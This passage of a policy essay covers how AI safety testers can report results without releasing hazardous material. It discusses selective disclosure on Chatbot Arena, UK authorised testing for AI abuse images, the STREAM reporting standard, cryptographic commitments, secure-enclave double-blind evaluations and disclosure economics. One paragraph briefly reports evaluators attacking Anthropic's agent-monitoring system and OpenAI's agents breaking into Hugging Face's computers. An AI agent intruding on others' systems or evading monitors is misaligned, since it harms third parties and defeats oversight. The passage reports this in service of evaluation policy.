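The company can log hidden prompts during the test, so they may not stay secret, in which case the tester has to write new ones. Hiding the prompts also does not hide the subject of the test, and the face-analysis companies show that a firm can concentrate on an audited task without having the test items.

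Hiding the prompts also stops outsiders from spotting bad questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls organisations that hide some or all of the evaluation process "private evaluators", and treats this secrecy as a source of risk even when they publish a ranking. The concern applies to AILuminate because industry staff help to write it. Contributors to *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, include people from Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, alongside academics and a member of the European Commission's AI Office. Industry staff know a great deal about how chatbots fail, but some of their employers sell or release models that the test could grade, so a careful buyer would want to know who can see the hidden prompts.

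### How hidden scores distorted a public ranking

Chatbot Arena was in some ways the most open test. A visitor to the website types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players from their wins and losses. Visitors write the prompts, so developers have no fixed list of items to steal.

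*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the ranking was nonetheless misleading. The site had let a small group of companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the study period. Other developers did not know about the policy.

The advantage comes partly from luck. Each rating is based on a limited number of votes, so it will be somewhat too high or too low. If a company enters ten identical copies of a model and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest rating will on average be about 31 points above the model's true level. The company then publishes only that rating.

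In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the chess scale, a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of games. Luck alone would produce a gain that large only if the ratings were very noisy, so the gain presumably also reflects real differences between the variants. A company does nothing wrong by trying ten different models and releasing the best one, but the ranking then unfairly compares its best of ten with a competitor's only attempt. The researchers also entered several variants of their own on the real website and found that entering more than one could give an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

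This was selective disclosure, which means publishing some results and withholding others under a rule that outsiders cannot fully check. It did more damage than hidden prompts would have. A tester who hides the prompts but publishes every score gives buyers a fair comparison, as long as the prompts are sound. On Chatbot Arena the public could write the prompts and vote, but the comparison was unfair because companies could discard scores they disliked. Common Sense Media avoids this problem by testing whatever product is on sale and giving its maker no veto.

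Someone who tests products for consumer harms needs to publish the scores but can keep the test items private. The tester should name the firm behind each score, describe the method, and say how many versions of each product it tried.

### Tests that are a crime without permission

That conclusion is hardest to defend for tests involving sexual images of children. To find out whether an image generator will produce such an image, a tester has to ask for one. If the safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess these images even when they come from an AI model, and testers with good intentions still risk prosecution.

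On 12 November 2025 the UK government proposed a way round this. According to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers would designate authorised testers, which could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. Testers could also check for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without the subject's consent. The government promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and to look after the researchers, who would have to see the material.

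The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF counted 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains how the permission would work. Parliament creates a defence for authorised testers, and ministers fill in the details through regulations that Parliament must approve. The Secretary of State can then authorise particular testers without another vote, attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A tester who breaks the conditions could face a criminal fine. The Secretary of State can also authorise people inside government departments, so in principle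 either a public testing institute or a charity could do this work.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet from the following month, describes the defence as a power to permit testing, so the Act does not itself authorise anyone. The Act also creates an offence of possessing a model adapted to make abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Testers may need to hold such models to study them, and the new defence can cover that too. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have their own defences.

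These tests protect children from harm that is happening now, but testers have to handle them almost like weapons tests. They cannot publish the images, and they should not publish prompts that got past a safeguard, because offenders could use them. They could still report that a named image generator produced illegal material in a certain number of attempts. As with a weapons score, it is better to give the company time to fix the fault before publishing, though delay helps much less with an open-weight model.

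The scheme the government described does not require developers to submit their models. The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025) reported that the NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted the tests to be compulsory. The memorandum sets out conditions, fees and penalties for testers but does not require them to publish what they find. Ministers' broad power to set conditions for authorisation seems to allow them to require publication. Unless they do, parents would learn which image generators had failed only if the testers chose to tell them.

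## Ways to report a result without releasing the hazard

People who test AI models for weapons capabilities, like those who check image generators for abuse images, can report what they found and keep the dangerous material secret. They can choose from several kinds of report between saying nothing and publishing everything, and the ones that reveal more let readers check more.

### Verdicts, bands and trends

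At minimum, a tester can report whether a model passed or failed against a stated threshold. Suppose an institute has 100 secret chemistry questions and announces in advance that a model passes if it answers fewer than 55 correctly. Readers can check that the institute set the threshold before the result and used the same one for the next model. They have to trust the institute on everything else, including whether 55 was a sensible threshold.

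A verdict also doesn't show how close a model came to failing or whether it passed by luck. A model that answers 54 questions correctly gets the same pass as one that answers 10. A model that would get 55% right in the long run has roughly a 46% chance of passing any one test, because the result depends partly on which questions come up. If its developer can take the test three times with fresh questions and announce only the best result, the chance of announcing a pass rises to about 84%.

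A score band or a trend over many models gives a better picture of the danger without exposing any one company. The tester might report that most leading models now match expert chemists on a test that none could match two years ago. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a similar trends report. Hospitals and legislators can use a finding like this because they mostly need to know how fast the danger is growing. It wouldn't help a parent choose an app, because it doesn't identify the apps that did badly.

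A carelessly reported trend in average scores can reveal the individual scores it was meant to hide. If nine models average 40% and the average rises to 43% when the institute adds a tenth, the tenth model scored 70%. Anyone who knows which model came out that month can identify it.

Averages can also mislead when the mix of tested models changes. Suppose four models averaged 50% last year. This year their successors average 70%, but the institute also tests four small models that average 20%. The overall average falls to 45% even though the leading models have become much more capable. Publishing the best score and the number of models tested at each date would prevent this mistake, though it would make the leading model easier to identify. Outsiders can partly check a reported trend by running a similar public test on open-weight models.

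### Hidden photographs and named scores

NIST has for years published the results of face-recognition tests while keeping the test data secret. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* describes a round of the programme that already used "sequestered" data, which developers had not seen. A developer sends NIST its software, and NIST runs it on hidden photographs and publishes the error rates beside the developer's name. The tests cover both verification (deciding whether two photographs show the same person) and identification (searching for a face in a large collection).

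The best-known result, from a 2019 study, is that false matches were far more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. The report, dated 19 December, describes tests on more than 18 million images, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. Readers learned the size of the problem without seeing the photographs, whose release could have compromised the privacy of the people shown and made the tests easier to game.

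Those figures are out of date because developers have replaced much of the software. NIST issued another demographic report in 2022. Its *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, showing how verification errors vary by age, sex and race.

The programme now has two parts, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers software that analyses images for other purposes. The programme runs continuously, but NIST lets a developer enter the main tests only once every four months. This limit helps protect the hidden photographs, because a developer who could submit every day might make small changes, keep the ones that raised its score, and gradually fit its product to photographs it had never seen.

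NIST paused its face and iris tests in the summer of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. New results were appearing by January 2026, when Entrust's software ranked 178th in one verification category, up from 289th for its predecessor, as Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported. Few companies would volunteer a rank of 289th, so NIST's results give buyers information that advertising would not.

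Companies advertise their good results. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved "top performance" in the identification test. A company can choose which result to mention, and its results can vary. In the same January update, Entrust's software ranked from 131st to 181st depending on the type of photograph.

Readers can compare every company on the same test and study NIST's published methods, but they can't check the photographs for mistakes, and they have to assume that each company sells the software it submitted. They have some reason to trust NIST, because it doesn't sell face-recognition software.

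A weapons tester could publish named overall scores in much the same way. The US testing centre has already published findings about the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST says it evaluated in April 2026. But NIST's face programme works because developers hand over their software. Chatbot developers rarely hand over their most advanced models, so a tester usually has to send them its secret questions.

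### Redacted reports and what they leave out

A redacted report is the full document with the dangerous parts cut and a statement of what the tester cut and why. Readers can follow the argument and judge whether the remaining evidence supports the conclusion, but they can't tell whether a cut protects the public or spares somebody embarrassment. If the report doesn't mark an omission, readers may miss it unless they have a list of what a complete report should contain.

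McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote such a list after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". A model report, also called a system card, is the document that a developer publishes about a new model and its tests. The standard's current version covers chemical and biological tests made up of fixed questions or tasks, and leaves out uplift studies and red teaming. Its 28 criteria ask for:

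- the threat that the test relates to, the results that would rule the danger in or out, and an example question with a response;
- the number and type of questions, and how the testers graded the answers;
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques the testers used to get its best performance;
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs;
- the scores of human experts, or a reason for not comparing the model with people;
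- the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, any notable disagreements about it, and how long the developer had to interpret the results before release.

STREAM assesses the report, not the test, so a poor test can do well if its developer describes it fully. Under STREAM, developers should leave hazardous details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party.

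Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers made separate assessments and then resolved their disagreements with the third. They also invited the companies to object. McCaslin and Righetti had helped write the standard they were applying.

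Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so 23 were left to compare. At least one report met 16 of these at least partly, and eight of them fully. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. For o3, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22.

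The gaps affected what readers could conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden progress in a dangerous field. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

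Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, which favored the model in that comparison. Even so, a reader of the original chart could not have known that the model was near expert level.

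Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or complicated planning. Reed and colleagues suggested publishing one example, with dangerous words removed if necessary.

Much of what the three reports left out would not have helped an attacker. Publishing an expert's average score on a virology test is harmless, and so is stating what result would change the developer's mind, which none of the reports did. Secrecy is easier to justify for the methods testers used to get the most out of a model, which no report fully described, because an attacker could copy them.

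Reed and colleagues chose companies whose reports were already among the most detailed, so their results probably make the industry's reporting at the time look better than it was. All three reports also came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether the standard improved reporting.

### Outside readers and later readers

Some outsiders can read the uncut report on the public's behalf. They need security clearance if the report contains classified information, and a confidentiality agreement if it contains only company secrets. The public can check who they are, who pays them and what they say afterwards. The public learns almost nothing if reviewers say only that they read the report. It would be more useful to know whether they saw all the transcripts, whether the cuts removed any evidence against the conclusion, and whether anybody disagreed.

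OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such a review. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, the company trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Repeating that work would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results. Over several weeks, the assessors received test records and training details and made recommendations.

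Reviewers like these can catch a bad method or an unjustified conclusion, but they are less likely to notice an experiment the company should have run and didn't. They may also soften their criticism if they want access next time. Where reviewers need clearance, the government that ran the test may also decide who can review it.

Delayed release eventually reveals the most, because everyone can read the report once the danger has passed. Gender Shades gave the face-analysis companies about seven weeks' notice before publication. A weapons tester could likewise delay releasing an overall score, and could publish old questions once experts have judged them harmless, though some questions may never be safe to publish.

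Delaying a report with no end date has much the same effect as refusing to publish it. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. A chatbot may be off the market well before five years have passed, so a late report on it might have only historical value. The tester can reduce this problem by announcing a publication date before the test and publicly explaining any extension. Readers of a delayed report also need to know that nobody changed the test in the meantime.

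### Fixing a test in advance

A cryptographic commitment deals with that problem. It works like putting a document in a sealed envelope and leaving the envelope in public view.

1. The tester puts the questions, answers, scoring rules and threshold into a file, and adds a long random number.
2. The tester runs the file through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The string acts as a fingerprint of the file.
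3. The tester publishes the fingerprint before testing the model and keeps the file secret.
4. After the test, the tester gives the file, including the random number, to a reviewer, or to everybody if the questions are no longer dangerous.
5. The reader repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published fingerprint, the file hasn't changed.

In symbols, the tester publishes c = H(r, m), where m is the test, r is the random number and H is the hash function. Changing a single comma in m gives a completely different c, and if H is a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same c.

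The random number matters when outsiders can guess the file's contents. Suppose a tester commits to a file containing only "pass" or "fail". Without the random number, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of both words and see which one matched.

A commitment proves that a file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the questions were good, that the tester used them, or that the score is right. A dishonest tester could also commit to 20 tests and later reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. To prevent this, testers could list every commitment in one public register and account for each one.

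A reviewer can find widespread problems by reading a sample of the test. If the tester first publishes a separate fingerprint of each of 200 questions, a public lottery can choose 20 for a cleared reviewer to inspect. If 20 of the 200 questions are faulty, the reviewer has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one. The tester can't swap bad questions for good ones after the draw, because the new questions wouldn't match the published fingerprints.

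### A test that neither side can see

Even with a commitment, running the test requires either the tester to trust the company with its questions or the company to trust the tester with its model. *Position* (2025) argues that testers need privacy as much as companies do, because without it outsiders may not trust the results or the testers' independence.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it never reveals. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a tester and a company can use one together:

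1. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off but no other privileges.
2. The enclave calculates a fingerprint of all the software it is running and signs it with a secret key that comes from the chip itself.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to.
4. The company uploads its model and the tester uploads its questions, both over encrypted connections.
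5. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Either can black out parts of its code, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the questions through the model and sends the results to whichever side the two had agreed on. It then shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

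The enclave hides the questions from the company and the model's inner workings from the tester. Both still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the protection would fail if the manufacturer leaked its secret keys or worked with the cloud provider to cheat. A flaw in the enclave's software could also let information out.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software called PySyft for this sort of cooperation, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that time. The trial showed that people could follow the procedure,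 but neither organisation had used it to protect a real secret.

Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 that outsiders had tested one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with hidden questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). One set came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and concerned harmful content in a Singaporean context. The other came from MLCommons' AILuminate, and staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) graded the model's answers.

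The AILuminate questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and cyberattacks, as well as hate speech and self-harm. The same procedure therefore protected questions about catastrophic misuse and questions about harm to ordinary users. However, the testers ran only the model. A consumer tester would also want to examine the Gemini app, including its accounts and age settings.

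Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weak points. Google's model used some proprietary code that was too much work to rewrite for the project, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of that code or confirm that it used only approved operations. Outsiders couldn't independently rebuild every part of the enclave's software to check its fingerprint. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

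That last point matters because Google owned both the model and the cloud computers. The procedure is supposed to let the tester work without trusting the company, but in this trial AVERI still had to trust Google quite a lot. An enclave run by another cloud provider, with another organisation checking the signatures, would be more convincing.

The technical report gives no scores for the model, so it is evidence that the participants could run a test this way, but not of how safe Gemini is. The participants wrote all the published accounts. The model was small enough to run on one graphics processor. The largest models need many, and the researchers haven't yet shown that the method works across more than one. Trask and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about a model.

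OpenMined has also tried PySyft on training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a project with the research group EleutherAI to let outsiders study a private training dataset without revealing sensitive information. A tester might use the same approach to look for contamination, though the project was more a demonstration of the method than a search for any particular problem.

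CAISI, the US testing centre, has signed an agreement with OpenMined to research ways of testing AI when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national-security reasons. NIST's *Announcement* (2026), published on 27 March, describes the aims of the research but gives no results.

Enclaves are most useful against gaming and the theft of trade secrets. They help less with information hazards, because somebody still has to read the model's answers and decide what to publish. They also don't solve the problem of classified questions, since officials would have to be willing to put those questions on the machine.

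### What the law lets companies cut

California and the European Union both provide for partial disclosure in their rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's rules are in a binding law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The EU's are in the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

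| | California's SB 53 | The EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and with each new model a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What they may cut | Details whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
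| What goes to officials only | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally | The full framework and model report, except for cuts that national-security law requires |

SB 53 requires something close to a redacted report with a statement of what was cut. The company must describe the nature of each cut and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the uncut version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, but no outsider has to approve the cuts in advance. The law requires a summary of the results but does not specify which tests to run or how much detail to give, so a company could comply and still leave out much of the information STREAM recommends.

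Under SB 53, companies report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public-records law. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that shows legislators the trend without identifying the companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports.

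The EU gives its officials more information than it promises the public. The AI Office receives a full model report, so it can check the company's reasoning, which readers of the summary can't do. Article 78 of the AI Act limits what officials can pass on. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, public and national security, classified information, and the conduct of investigations. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

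Article 78 allows official warnings and keeps the exceptions in EU trade-secrets law, such as the one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. If the AI Office found a serious fault, it could therefore say so without publishing the company's report. But the Article doesn't require it to publish anything, and a cautious official could easily treat the Article's list of protected information as a reason to say nothing.

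### One chemical test, reported three ways

An invented case shows what each choice costs. A government institute tests a chatbot called Larch on 200 hidden questions about chemistry that is relevant to weapons. It could publish only a verdict:

> With its safeguards removed, Larch scored above the institute's threshold for concern, which is the average score of expert chemists. The institute set this threshold before the test. The developer has since strengthened the safeguards.

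It could instead publish a redacted report with a named score:

> Larch 2.1, with its safeguards removed, answered 122 of 200 questions correctly (61%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points). Twelve expert chemists averaged 45%. The version on sale refused 186 questions and answered 6 of the other 14 correctly. The institute tested one version of the model, once, and published a fingerprint of the questions and scoring rules beforehand. It has withheld the questions, the transcripts and the scores by topic, because they would show where the model is most useful to an attacker. Two outside chemists with security clearance read the full report. Both agreed with the conclusion, and one thought the institute should also have published the range of the experts' scores.

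The full report, for the developer and cleared reviewers, would go further:

> Larch answered 62 of 80 questions correctly on topic A, 49 of 70 on topic B and 11 of 50 on topic C. Annex 1 names the topics and contains every question, answer and transcript. Annex 2 describes the six correct answers that got past the safeguards, and the developer's changes in response.

A legislator can learn from the verdict that Larch is a concern, but not whether it barely crossed the threshold or easily beat the experts. The redacted report shows which is true. It also shows that the version on sale refused most of the questions but still answered six correctly, which the developer's customers and competitors might want to know.

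An attacker who saw the topic names and the score for each would know to rely on Larch for topics A and B but not for C. The developer needs the same breakdown to decide which safeguards to strengthen first.

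## The argument that one institution cannot credibly do both

The invented institute that tested Larch told its readers what it had cut and why. Suppose it also rates chatbots for families, and it publishes ratings for every popular chatbot except one. When reporters ask about the missing rating, a spokesman says the institute does not comment on security matters. The chatbot may have a flaw that an attacker could use, or it may have done badly and belong to a company whose cooperation the institute needs.

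The argument against a combined institution generalises from that case:

1. A body that tests for hazardous capabilities has to withhold some results.
2. Outsiders can't check why it withheld a particular result, because the evidence for the reason is secret too.
3. The officials who decide what to withhold also control the consumer programme.
4. So when the institution publishes nothing about a consumer product, the cause may be security or embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which.
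5. People who can't tell will stop relying on the consumer programme, which then loses its credibility.

The loss of credibility would hurt the consumer programme more than the security one. A weapons tester can do much of its work by convincing a few people who have seen the evidence, while a consumer tester has to convince the public, which hasn't seen it. NIST has already faced suspicion over an encryption standard it developed with the NSA.

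### The same argument from the security side

A duty to publish could in turn damage the hazard programme. A company that lends an unreleased model to a security tester expects the tester to report faults privately. If the tester's colleagues have to publish faults in named products, the company's lawyers will ask what else the institution might make public.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. The company may be reluctant to share board minutes or incident reports, because someone may then be able to compel their disclosure. Employees may also censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see.

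Security agencies have similar reasons to withhold information. The NNSA might not have shared its list of warning signs with a body that had to publish the basis of its ratings.

If a voluntary scheme requires publication, a developer can leave, or it can stay and submit only the models it expects to do well. Charnock and colleagues warn of this kind of selection when developers choose the timing of reviews.

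Some developers have nonetheless accepted publication. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The evaluators reported publicly on both, and OpenAI extended the second visit from two days to six so that they could fix weaknesses in earlier drafts. But these are only two cases, both companies had agreed to the visits, and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about an attack on another company. The evaluators at OpenAI also couldn't question the model involved. The cases show that publication doesn't always deter developers, but they don't show that a general duty to publish would be harmless.

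### Why silence usually counts as bad news

Both arguments depend on what people conclude from silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who knows how good his product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller may stay silent but may not lie.

Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, they can conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even if he is the only seller and will never see these customers again.

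Kevin Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate the reasoning with student grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 tell employers their average. Employers will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of everyone else. Every student above 2.9 now gains by disclosing. Once they do, the average among silent students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose too, and this continues until practically everyone has disclosed.

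Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot falsify them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The paper also considers a buyer who has time to take in only a few pieces. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A parent should read a one-page rating in the same way if the institute chose which of its results to print.

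Like a seller, a testing institute may want to withhold a result, either to spare a company it depends on or to hide its own mistake. If everybody knew which products it had tested, and that it had no legitimate reason to withhold anything, a missing rating would look as bad as a terrible one, so the institute would gain nothing by hiding a failure.

### What changes when silence may be innocent

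Grossman assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom assumes that buyers can detect concealment. Milgrom acknowledged that his assumption was extreme and left the case where buyers can't detect concealment for later work.

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In the one that matters here, as Smith's notes explain it, a manager may have no news and be unable to prove it. Investors can't distinguish him from a manager who is hiding bad news, so they value every silent company somewhere between what it would be worth with no news and with bad news. A company with bad news is then valued more highly than if its manager had disclosed it. Smith adds that the same thing can happen when a manager has information but can't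 credibly convey it, which is close to the position of an official holding a classified result. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, silence can also be innocent because a product test sometimes gives no clear answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a security exception can help managers hide failures. An institute tests 100 consumer products, and 20 fail. It withholds the results for 30 products on security grounds, regardless of whether they passed. If those products fail at the same rate as the rest, 6 of them failed. The other 70 include 14 failures, and managers suppress half of those to avoid embarrassment. The public sees no result for 37 products, 13 of which failed, so a product with no published result has a 35% chance of having failed.

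If security were not a reason to withhold results, managers who suppressed half of the failures would leave 10 gaps, and anyone who noticed a gap would know that a failure had been suppressed.

| Results withheld for security | Products with no published result | Failures among them | Chance that a silent product failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| 30 | 37 | 13 | 35% |
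| 60 | 64 | 16 | 25% |

A product picked at random from all 100 has a 20% chance of having failed, so in the last row silence is only slight evidence of failure. The published results are also misleading, because in the 30% case 7 of the 63 are failures, or 11%, which is about half the true rate. Companies that did nothing wrong come under suspicion too, since 24 of the 37 products with no published result passed.

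The illustration assumes that managers always suppress half of the failures they can. In Dye's model the temptation grows with the excuse. Suppose that scores run evenly from 0 to 100, that a fraction p of results stays secret for innocent reasons, and that the institute wants every product to look as good as possible. It will hide any score lower than the one readers would assume for a silent product. The cut-off T is therefore equal to the average score of all the silent products, which gives

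T = 100 × √p / (1 + √p).

If 30% of results are secret for innocent reasons, the institute hides every score below about 35. At 10%, it hides scores below about 24, and at 1%, it still hides scores below about 9. Even a small exception can hide the scores of the worst products, which parents most need to hear about.

An independent test can sometimes reveal that the institute has withheld a result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, pointed out that when investors learn bad news from another source, a manager may release bad news he had withheld, because it is less bad than what they now fear. The timing shows that he had withheld it. Similarly, a charity's alarming report on a chatbot might prompt the institute to publish a milder result it had kept secret.

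### Do people notice what is missing?

Real people are less suspicious than the buyers in these models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback.

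Parents rarely get such feedback about a chatbot. If they behave like the players in the experiment, a combined institution could suppress failures and keep its good name for years, so the last step of the argument would be wrong as a prediction. Users would still be misled. In the illustration, a parent who assumes that a chatbot with no published result is average would put its chance of failure at 20% when it is really 35%. Reporters and competitors would probably notice the gaps first, and the institution might then lose its credibility all at once.

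### Giving the consumer programme its own publication rule

The argument is much weaker if the security exception doesn't apply to consumer tests. Consumer scores are of little use to attackers, so withholding 30% of them for security reasons would be very hard to justify. If security justified withholding only one result in 100, and managers behaved as before, a product with no published score would have about a 93% chance of having failed.

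The exception probably can't disappear altogether, because the two kinds of test overlap. Consumer testers might find that a role-playing prompt gets a chatbot to encourage a teenager's eating disorder, and the same prompt might unlock advice about nerve agents. Officials would then have a good reason to keep the prompt secret, and perhaps to delay the report until the company had fixed the fault, but not to hide the chatbot's name or score for ever. A rule could let them withhold the prompt but require them to publish the name and score by a fixed date.

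Such a rule has to be public and hard to revoke. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the US government had finalized its new framework in August without releasing the document or the testing metrics. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are following a rule that hasn't been published. The US testing centre also had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so a new Commerce Secretary could presumably drop any publication rule the centre had adopted for itself.

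### Letting an outsider check the reasons

The second premise, that outsiders can't check the reason for secrecy, is false if even one outsider can check it. In the illustration, a reviewer with a security clearance reads the 37 withheld results and certifies the 30 that officials withheld for genuine security reasons. The other 7 get no certificate, so everybody can treat them as failures. The certified products again have a 20% chance of failure, the same as the whole group. Readers still don't know how any of those 30 products did, but the missing results no longer mislead them, and managers have nothing to gain from suppressing the next failure.

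This depends on the reviewer being willing to refuse certification. If the reviewer wrongly certifies 3 of the 7, the certified group has 33 products and 9 failures, or 27%. If the reviewer certifies everything, readers can infer only what they could before from silence, but the institute can now point to an independent review.

For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. In a government institute, the request to redact might come from an intelligence agency, and a reviewer would need the authority to contradict that agency publicly. They also worry that evaluators who spend a long time inside a company may lose their independence, and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically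 review the findings. A reviewer who spent years among security officials would need similar supervision.

### Sharing experts without sharing control

Both programmes need people who can run a model on thousands of questions, check an automatic grader against human marks and calculate a margin of error. In Google DeepMind's double-blind trial, the same set-up handled questions about nuclear weapons and self-harm. Two institutions would have to fill many of these roles twice, or compete for the same people.

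The third premise concerns control, though, and the same experts can work for both programmes while different officials decide what each one publishes. The question is how far up the separation goes. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas. By November the head of NIST was also filling in at the security testing centre, so the same official oversaw both programmes.

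The third premise is really an objection to common political control, so moving the consumer programme to another agency wouldn't necessarily help. The same minister or president could oversee both agencies and ask them to go easy on a company.

### Could security work help the consumer programme?

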